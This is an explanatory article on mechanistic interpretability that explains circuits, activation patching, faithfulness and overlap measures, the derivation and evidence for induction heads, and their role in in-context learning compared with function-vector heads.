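# Circuits as an explanation of transfer in neural networks: induction heads, superposition and shared components

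## What circuits are and why they might explain transfer

A circuit is a small subset of a neural network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies circuits, tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal computations as well as its answers. Researchers first used circuits to explain single skills. Some now use them to explain transfer, which occurs when what a model learned from one kind of input helps it succeed on another, or changes its behaviour there.

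Arithmetic shows why transfer needs explaining. People who can work out 2 + 5 can also work out two plus five, but language models carry this skill across notations less reliably. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same addition and subtraction problems in several notations. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits ("44 + 22 =") and 36.4% with English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals").

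One explanation is that different parts of the network process the two notations. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what each part computes, and changing one part alters the output for every input that depends on it. So if the same parts add both digits and number words, what the model learns from digits also applies to words. If different parts handle the words, the model has to learn addition again from the much smaller number of sums that people write out in words. The hypothesis is that behaviour carries over when both kinds of input use the same internal parts. Harmful changes to a shared part should therefore spread just as useful ones do.

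Shared parts could also be incidental. A part that only helps output a number would appear in the circuits for both digits and words, so finding it there would not show where the addition happens. De Varda and colleagues found that overlap correlates with accuracy, but they have no theory of why.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model starts with a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At first, the stream at the last position holds little more than the word "in", which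 doesn't help the model name a city.

Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, so a head can bring information about the Colosseum to the position of "in". The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, through a layer of artificial neurons. MLP blocks often supply stored facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), and the city where a landmark stands is one such fact. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit of "Rome", the more probable "Rome" is as the next token.

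Leaving aside a rescaling step, the whole computation at a position is a sum:

final vector = starting vector + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + (the same for layer 2) + …

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this sum. The heads within a layer also work independently and add their results. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one term and run the rest of the model as usual. The sum also makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever a later component uses an earlier one's output. A circuit is a part of that graph. Depending on the study, the nodes may be whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activation space.

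### From image models to language models

Research on circuits began with image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened a series of articles on circuits in the online journal Distill with *Zoom In*. They worked at OpenAI and had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of image models, mainly InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims, all of which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network. The second is that weighted connections join features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, which they named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

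Their best-supported example was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each neuron to a different orientation. The group tested these neurons on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and the one for the next orientation began. They also found that earlier curve detectors excite later ones of similar orientation and inhibit those of opposing orientation. When they used this understanding to set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, the replacements behaved much like the originals.

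A circuit for dog heads is more relevant to transfer. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, then joins them in neurons that respond to either. A later part of the network that takes its input from these neurons needs to learn about dogs only once for both directions. But the same network also spreads its representation of cars over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This is a case of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

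Olah and colleagues had only what they called "anecdotal" evidence for universality. They had repeatedly found curve detectors and a few other simple features in image models with different designs. The evidence has since grown, but unevenly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the claim, that models converge on similar algorithms, from a strong form, that their internal representations also converge, and find the weak form better supported.

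It is not obvious what would make two circuits in different models "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which they might match: what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight space they occupy. Trott then tracked attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size, each from a different random starting point. The heads appeared after roughly two billion tokens of text in nearly every run, but their positions in the network varied much more. Universality concerns similarities between networks, whereas the hypothesis about transfer concerns different inputs to one network. Universality still matters in practice because, without some of it,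 an explanation of transfer in one model would not help explain transfer in another.

Olah and several others applied the approach to language models at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They found induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They conceded that they had had much less success with MLP blocks and called this a major weakness. This weakness matters for the arithmetic puzzle because the units that de Varda and colleagues compare between digits and words are all MLP neurons.

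### Finding a circuit and checking it

The simplest test is ablation, which means removing a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checking how the model's output changes. Suppose that ablating an MLP block stops the model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The block matters for this completion, but its role is still unclear. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, besides recalling where the Colosseum is, the model has to detect that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location, and the ablated block might have served any of these purposes.

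Activation patching narrows this down by copying a part's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the output of one MLP block with the saved version. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Everything the two prompts have in common stays fixed. The same procedure would locate the parts that carry information about the language if the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

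Copying a part's activations from a corrupted prompt into the normal one tests whether the part is necessary, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting either the head or the neuron removes the answer. If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing, so a researcher who only tried restoring parts would miss the head.

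Ablation can make a component look dispensable even though the model normally relies on it, because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail.

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every part, which is impractical for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that replaces each experiment with an estimate:

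estimated effect of a part = (activation on normal prompt − activation on corrupted prompt) × slope

The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as that part's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2.5 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.5 on the Louvre prompt, and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is (2.5 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.6. One backward pass gives the slopes for all parts, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy note this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, where they apply the method to the connections between parts. However, a slope is accurate only near the point where it is measured. If the response is flat there and steep further on, the estimate for an important part is close to zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two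 ways attribution patching misses important parts and proposed a corrected version.

Having ranked the parts, researchers keep the top ones and ask whether they suffice. The usual measure is faithfulness, how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated or patched. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

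faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong alternative, and "empty" means a model in which every part runs on activations from a corrupted prompt. A standard test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence with the one of two names that was not repeated: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end in "Mary". Say the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 5, the empty one by 1 and the circuit alone by 4.2. Faithfulness is then 3.2 / 4, or 0.8. The score can pass 1, if the circuit leaves out parts that worked against the right answer, and it can fall below 0.

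High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about which box held which object, a single circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks.

Researchers compare two circuits directly by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 parts each with 25 in common have an overlap of 25/175, or 0.14, which is close to the average that de Varda and colleagues report between digits and English number words. Their circuits each contained 1% of a model's neurons, and two random selections of that size would overlap by only about 0.005.

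The measured overlap also depends on how many neurons are counted as part of each circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems, and finds that the overlap peaks and then declines as the circuits grow. The highest-ranked neurons form a small core shared across the formats, while lower-ranked ones are more specific to one format.

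Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that they perform different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Several sets of connections can do the same job, and which one the search procedure finds depends partly on chance.

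### Transfer of behaviour and carry-over of circuits

People use "transfer" to mean several things, which require different evidence. A model can continue a pattern in its prompt even when the tokens never appeared side by side in its training data, for instance by completing an invented name that appeared earlier in the prompt. It can reuse components from one task in another. It can extend a skill to a new language or notation, such as adding numbers written as words. Further training on a narrow set of examples can also change its behaviour on very different inputs, sometimes for the worse.

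Researchers can readily observe transfer only when they train a model further, because they can then compare how it handles one kind of input before and after it learns from another. Studies of tasks, languages and notations mostly examine a finished model whose training text contained all of them. If such a model uses one circuit for both English and Spanish, that is consistent with transfer, but the circuit alone does not show what the model learned from each language.

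A circuit carries over when it is found on one set of inputs and still explains the model's behaviour on another. This needs its own test because patching results, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, hold only for the kind of prompts a researcher has tried. Transfer, which concerns only behaviour, doesn't guarantee carry-over, since a model may answer both sets of questions well by different means. Rai and colleagues took four tasks that their models performed reasonably well and varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits carried over in both directions in 43, in one direction only in 86, and in neither in 7. The reverse also happens, when a model engages the circuit that serves it well on digits but still gets a sum in words wrong because something else fails.

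Carry-over is hardest to measure where transfer fails, which is where we most want to measure it. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model, so if the full model barely favours the right answer on the new inputs, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the score becomes erratic. De Varda and colleagues avoid this by tracing the parts behind whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong.

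## How attention heads combine into an induction head

Elhage and colleagues showed how a small model can complete an invented name that appeared earlier in its prompt. Their models typically had 12 attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and none had MLP blocks. Apart from calculating where to attend, such a model only multiplies vectors by matrices and adds the results. A researcher can therefore expand the whole computation into a sum of terms and study each one.

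### What an attention head computes

At each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the residual stream. It uses four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, while K and V turn the vector at each available position into a key and a value. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query, which is larger the better the two line up. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mix by O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

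The four matrices only ever act in pairs. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ the stream at a position the head can attend to, then

score of j = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

output at i = sum over j of (attention weight of j) × (OV) xⱼ

The product QᵀK is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product OV is its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. Although both are called circuits, each is a single matrix inside one head. Software keeps the four matrices separate because that is much faster, but the result is the same.

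The current position affects the attention weights but not (OV) xⱼ. Two positions that attend equally to the same earlier token therefore receive the same information from it. If a researcher records the attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in the next, the logits become a sum of contributions, one from each token along each path through the model.

### Models with no layers or one layer

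A model with no layers converts the current token into a vector with an embedding matrix E and converts that vector straight into logits with an unembedding matrix U:

logits = U E t

Here t is the current token, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. The model has no information about earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every deeper transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to logits, which tends to supply the bigram statistics that other parts of the model miss. In language models with MLP blocks, much of the bigram prediction happens outside this path. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) traced it to less than 0.2% of a model's parameters, concentrated in the first MLP layer.

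Adding one layer of attention adds one term per head:

logits at i = U E tᵢ + sum over heads and positions j of (attention weight of j) × U (OV) E tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. It also makes the weights readable, because combining a head's two circuits with the embedding and unembedding gives two tables with a row and a column for every token. One table lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the other how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token.

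Together, the tables give skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A raises the predicted probability that C comes right after B. In one model, for example, an earlier "Israel" raised the probability of "nes" after the fragment "K", as in "Knesset". Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, where C is the same token as A. Some heads copied words that are tokenised differently with and without a preceding space. "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, and these heads attended from "R" back to the whole name and raised the probability of "alph".

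Because a skip-trigram involves three tokens but each table covers only two, a head that promotes certain skip-trigrams must also promote others. Suppose one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Its output then depends only on "keep", so it promotes "mind" and "bay" in both places, which also produces "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives a similar case from counting, where a head that has learned "one … two three" and "one … four five" must also promote "one … four three". The model can avoid the error if different heads handle the two patterns.

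This is harmful transfer on a very small scale. What the head learned from phrases with "at" changes its predictions after "in", because it uses the same OV circuit for both. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights, but did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy. They thought the tradeoff was probably worthwhile for the model overall.

Skip-trigrams only approximate what one layer can compute, because attention weights must sum to 1 and tokens therefore compete for attention. A head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" could also attend very strongly to words found mainly in recipes, while adding nothing to the output from them. In a recipe, "keep" would then lose its effect. Seeing this interaction requires comparing the scores of different table entries. Even a fully readable one-layer model is hard to understand as a whole, because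 each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

### How heads in different layers compose

Heads in the first layer of a two-layer model add their outputs to the residual stream, which heads in the second layer then read. Two heads compose when the later one uses the earlier one's output to compute its queries, keys or values.

Nanda illustrates the three kinds of composition with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in". In query composition, the earlier output changes what the current position's query matches. For example, an earlier component has added to "in" the information that the previous word is "located", so the query favours positions with information about places. In key composition, the earlier output changes how well another position matches the query. For example, information at "Tower" that it ends a proper noun raises that position's score. In value composition, the earlier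 output changes what the head moves but not the scores. If an earlier component has added "is in Paris" to the residual stream at "Tower", a later head that attends there can move this fact to "in".

Value composition makes two heads work like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If a head in each layer attends to the previous token, the pair can also fetch information from two tokens back. In an exercise on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site that published the framework, the reader builds such a pair by hand. The first-layer head copies four dimensions of the previous token. The second-layer head copies three more, plus one that the first-layer head had already copied there from the token before. The pair thus uses seven eighths of its capacity for the previous token and one eighth for the token before it, without needing a whole head that attends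 two tokens back.

A two-layer model with 12 heads in each layer has 144 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads across the two layers. The model's logits are the sum of terms from the direct path, the individual heads and the virtual heads.

Query and key composition do not show up as separate terms in the logits, since they act on the attention weights. To see them, one has to expand the scores. Let x be a token's starting vector and u whatever the first layer has added to it. A second-layer head then computes

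score of j = (xᵢ + uᵢ)ᵀ (QᵀK) (xⱼ + uⱼ)

which multiplies out into four terms. The term with xᵢ and xⱼ compares two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. The term with uᵢ and xⱼ is query composition, the term with xᵢ and uⱼ is key composition, and the last term combines both. The induction head needs only the key-composition term.

### Deriving the induction head

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. An induction head at the second A should attend to B and predict that B comes next. But the starting vector at B holds B's identity and nothing about the token before it. A first-layer head cannot detect that this B follows an A, so one layer is not enough.

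A previous-token head in the first layer supplies the missing information. At every position j it attends to position j − 1 and writes a copy of the token there into the stream. In symbols, uⱼ = (OV)₁ xⱼ₋₁, where the subscript 1 marks the previous-token head. Putting this into the key-composition term gives

score of j = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK)₂ (OV)₁ xⱼ₋₁

where the subscript 2 marks the induction head. The score now compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If the combined matrix (QᵀK)₂ (OV)₁ gives a large result when the two tokens are the same and a small one otherwise, the induction head attends to whatever came after the earlier copy. It then needs an OV circuit that copies, so that attending to a token raises that same token's logit.

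Our example text is "Ms Zorvex waved and Ms Zor", and we assume that the model splits the invented surname into the tokens "Zor" and "vex". In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, every text also starts with a special marker, which is at position 0 here.

| Position | Token | Previous-token head attends to | Induction head attends to | Token promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms | 0 (start marker) | 0 (start marker) | none |
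| 2 | Zor | 1 (Ms) | 0 (start marker) | none |
| 3 | vex | 2 (Zor) | 0 (start marker) | none |
| 4 | waved | 3 (vex) | 0 (start marker) | none |
| 5 | and | 4 (waved) | 0 (start marker) | none |
| 6 | Ms | 5 (and) | 2 (Zor) | Zor |
| 7 | Zor | 6 (Ms) | 3 (vex) | vex |

The prediction at position 7 comes about as follows:

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at position 3 attends to position 2 and writes "preceded by Zor" into the stream at "vex".
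2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 7 forms its query from the current token, "Zor".
3. The query matches the key at position 3, which carries "preceded by Zor". It does not match position 2, although "Zor" itself stands there, because the key at position 2 carries "preceded by Ms".
4. The induction head attends to position 3. Its OV circuit reads the token there, "vex", and raises the logit of "vex".

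The residual stream holds the previous token's identity and the current token's identity in different directions, so the head's key can use the first and its value can use the second. At position 3, the head matches on "Zor" and copies "vex".

The head can attend sharply to a match. With made-up scores of 8 for a matching position, 3 for the start marker and 0 for every other position, softmax at position 7 puts about 99% of the attention on "vex". At position 5, where nothing matches, about 80% goes to the start marker, whose value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing.

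The derivation does not depend on which tokens A and B are. The combined matrix tests whether two tokens are identical, and the OV circuit passes on whatever token it receives, so no weight has to record that "vex" follows "Zor". A bigram table would need an entry for that pair. A copying head in a one-layer model would learn to attend from "Zor" to "vex" only if the training text had made that sequence plausible, and it would then promote "vex" after "Zor" even if the earlier "vex" had followed some other token.

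The induction head is thus the clearest small example of the hypothesis about transfer. Every repeated pair in the training text adjusts the same two heads, and what they learn applies to all other pairs. It does not extend to tokens that are new to the model, since the matrices have to handle each token's vector correctly. The prediction also depends on the text repeating itself. Once the model has produced "vex", the induction head promotes "waved", whether or not Ms Zorvex waves again. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) state more generally that the head can work outside the training distribution as long as patterns early in the text are representative of later ones.

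A model can produce the same behaviour with a different circuit, which Nanda calls pointer arithmetic. A first-layer head attends from the second "Zor" to the first and copies the first one's position, 2. A second-layer head uses that position in its query, adds one, and attends to position 3. This is query composition, and it requires a model that stores positions in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues' models add positions only when computing queries and keys, so a head cannot pass them on. Nanda notes that models which do store learned positions in the stream seem to form induction heads less easily, and guesses that having two possible circuits weakens the training signal for each.

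### How well the evidence supports the derivation

Elhage and colleagues picked out the induction heads because they read unusually strongly from an earlier head, and the heads' attention patterns then suggested what they do. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, several second-layer heads attended to earlier copies of the next token, for instance inside the repeated name "Dursley". A head could do this on ordinary text by relying on which tokens usually go together, so the group also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Such text is far from anything in the training data, and its only regularity is the repetition. The heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token. Olsson and colleagues later defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends in this way and copies the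 token it attends to.

Good performance on random tokens shows what the heads do. To check how they do it, Elhage and colleagues examined the weights. The score by which they had picked out the heads measures how much a later head reads from an earlier one. For key composition it is

composition score = ‖(QᵀK)₂ (OV)₁‖ / (‖(QᵀK)₂‖ × ‖(OV)₁‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. From this they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The score was high between the induction heads and a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, and they saw no other significant composition in the model.

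That last finding was wrong because the group's software had reordered the matrices in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this measure of size. The resulting scores happened to be especially sensitive to induction. The corrected scores still show strong key composition with the previous-token head, but they also show that two of the induction heads read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

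A high composition score only means that one head reads from another. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test whether the weights also match and copy tokens, as the derivation requires. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if multiplying by M only rescales it, so that Mv = λv. For an OV circuit written out over the vocabulary, an eigenvector is a weighted group of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to the group raises the logits of the same group, which is a form of copying. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In one of the one-layer models, 10 out of 12 heads had eigenvalues that suggested substantial copying.

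The same test works for matching when applied to the key-composition term of the QK circuit. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits, as expected from the derivation. The researchers had selected these heads by their composition scores, but they concluded that the argument was not circular, because strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. The test shows copying only on average, because, as they acknowledged, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

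They also measured how much the different paths contribute to the model's predictions, using an ablation that removes terms of the expanded equation instead of whole heads. They first ran the model and saved its attention weights. In a second run, they held those weights fixed and saved each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In a third run, they added these saved outputs to the residual stream, which restored the individual heads but not the virtual ones. Each further run included paths that pass through one more head. The change in prediction error between runs measures how much each group of paths contributes.

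In the ablation, virtual heads contributed little, and among individual heads, those in the second layer mattered most. This supports leaving value composition out of the explanation. But the ablation keeps the attention weights fixed, so it does not test key composition, which the derivation depends on.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a stricter test on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing takes an explanation of a circuit and replaces the activations it treats as irrelevant with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before. The test used tokens after which induction is especially helpful. Running the induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then checked how much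 of this gap each explanation could close.

The simple derivation closed only 35% of the gap. It assumes that the value and the query come from the token's starting vector alone and that the key comes from the previous-token head alone. When these assumptions were tested one at a time, the one about values closed 90% of the gap, the one about keys 79%, and the one about queries 51%. More detailed versions closed between 86% and 91%. In these, the induction heads also use the two tokens before the current one, so a match on "D" and "urs" together is stronger evidence for "ley" than a match on "urs" alone. Several first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token also help form the query.

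The low figure weakens the derivation less than it may seem to. Elhage and colleagues had presented their circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head and noted that some models match further back. Some of the people behind the 2022 paper guessed the result of the scrubbing experiment roughly correctly when the researchers described it to them. Matching several tokens is still matching by identity, so it works for new names too. But the real circuit depends somewhat on content. Its previous-token head behaves differently around quotation marks and after "a" or "an", and in "I've" it can skip the apostrophe and attend to "I". Saanum (2025) likewise found that some induction heads use the tokens before a match to identify which of several earlier continuations is likely to recur.

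The circuit is also easy to overlook with the usual tools. An attention pattern shows that the head at position 7 attends to "vex", but not that it does so because of "Zor" at position 2. Gradient-based attribution methods can miss this too, because they make the matching token appear less important as the attention weight approaches 1. The gradient of an attention weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when p is 99%.

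This analysis concerns very small models, and most of their heads do something other than induction. MLP blocks make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected their method to cover less than a third of a large language model. But they found that large models also form many induction heads through the same key composition with a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues later asked how much of in-context learning these heads explain.

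## What induction heads contribute to in-context learning

In-context learning happens when a model improves at a task by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Completing "Zor" with "vex" because the name appeared earlier is a simple case, and translating a word after a few translated examples is a harder one. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. If they are right, one small circuit explains much of how language models handle new text and tasks. Later experiments support the proposal on one measure of in-context learning but count against it on another.

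The better-known measure is few-shot accuracy. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, and researchers count how often the model gets a new case right. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it:

in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A score of −0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, because e^0.4 is about 1.5. The score does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but the group acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

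### The phase change

The group followed 34 models through training. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and the full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the gain between the two positions jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then hardly changed. The jump came within the first few billion tokens, which for the large models was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

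Olsson and colleagues detected induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, and found that the heads formed in the same window of training in which in-context learning improved. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot build an induction head, never acquired much in-context learning. The researchers call the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. It is visible as a bump in the overall loss curve, where the effect of learning a skill such as arithmetic would be tiny.

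The models' predictions changed the way induction heads would change them. On the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the end of the name "Dursleys" became much easier to predict where the name had already appeared. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because both earlier cases of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Nothing in the training schedule explained the timing, and small models trained only on books went through the same change. But something else might have formed at the same time. For example, the phase change could be when a model first learns to compose heads across layers, which would make induction possible along with other mechanisms. The group also had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one, so a coincidence in time is weaker evidence for the full-scale models.

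The flat in-context learning score after the phase change is also hard to interpret. It is about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, although the large model predicts better at every position. Most of the large model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. Reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder from that better starting point, and mechanisms other than induction may account for part of the reduction.

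### Interventions on small models

For a stronger test, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. In an ordinary model, a previous-token head has to write "preceded by Zor" at the position of "vex". The modified models mix neighbouring keys directly:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a modified transformer in which each head mixes the key at each position with the key before it. Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1, which sets the current key's share of the mix. If "vex" follows "Zor" and s is close to 0, the key at "vex" is nearly the key of "Zor", so the head can find the right position without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models went through the phase change, a sudden jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models went through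 it earlier than usual. This result ties the jump to induction more closely than timing alone does. The paper takes this to show that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but acknowledges that larger models might also use other mechanisms.

The most direct evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablating induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP blocks, but the size of that effect is harder to interpret because some of the learning may come from attention and MLP blocks working together. Backup heads may also mask part of the effect. The paper has no ablations for full-scale models, so its causal evidence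 covers only models with up to six layers.

### The case for large models

For larger models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copy repeated random tokens, which makes them induction heads, but also match more abstract patterns. In a text that gave the same sentence in English, French and German, one such head attended to the word in the earlier versions that corresponded to the next word, even where the word order differed.

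Another head handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. These heads seem to look for something similar to the current token, whereas a simple induction head looks for the same token. The examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they cover only a few selected heads, so they don't establish how much of in-context learning works this way.

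Another argument is based on how induction heads work. They look up earlier cases and repeat what followed, much like a nearest-neighbour method in statistics, and such methods improve with more data. Induction heads should therefore contribute something in any model that has them, though this argument doesn't establish how much. The group also pointed out that large models resembled small ones on every measurement it made. But it noted that large models have many more heads, and that other composed circuits might form during the phase change and together contribute more than induction does.

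Olsson and colleagues graded each argument as evidence that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
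| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | no data |
| Some heads match abstract patterns | – | – | plausibility |
| The mechanism implies a contribution | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy |

### Function vectors

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", an induction head could find an earlier colon and promote the word after it, "cold" or "short", but the right answer, "small", appears nowhere in the prompt. The model has to work out that the task is to give opposites, then find the opposite of "big".

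Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, traced this ability to attention heads that write a summary of the task into the residual stream. The summary is called a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find the heads that carry it:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output.
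2. Shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot: short, tall: cold"), so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace one head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from step 1. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's function-vector score.

This is activation patching with an averaged activation. The average comes from many different questions, so it can only carry what the prompts have in common, which is mainly the task, and not the answer to the current question.

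The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt added such vectors to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers while the models processed shuffled prompts. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. The later layers evidently do the remaining computation, such as finding the opposite of "big".

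### Ablating one type of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five, the overlap between the two groups was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for function vectors. Ablating induction heads may therefore also damage the function-vector mechanism.

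To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, researchers ablated the top heads of one type but spared any that ranked in the top 2% for the other. They ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the difference between the two types grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

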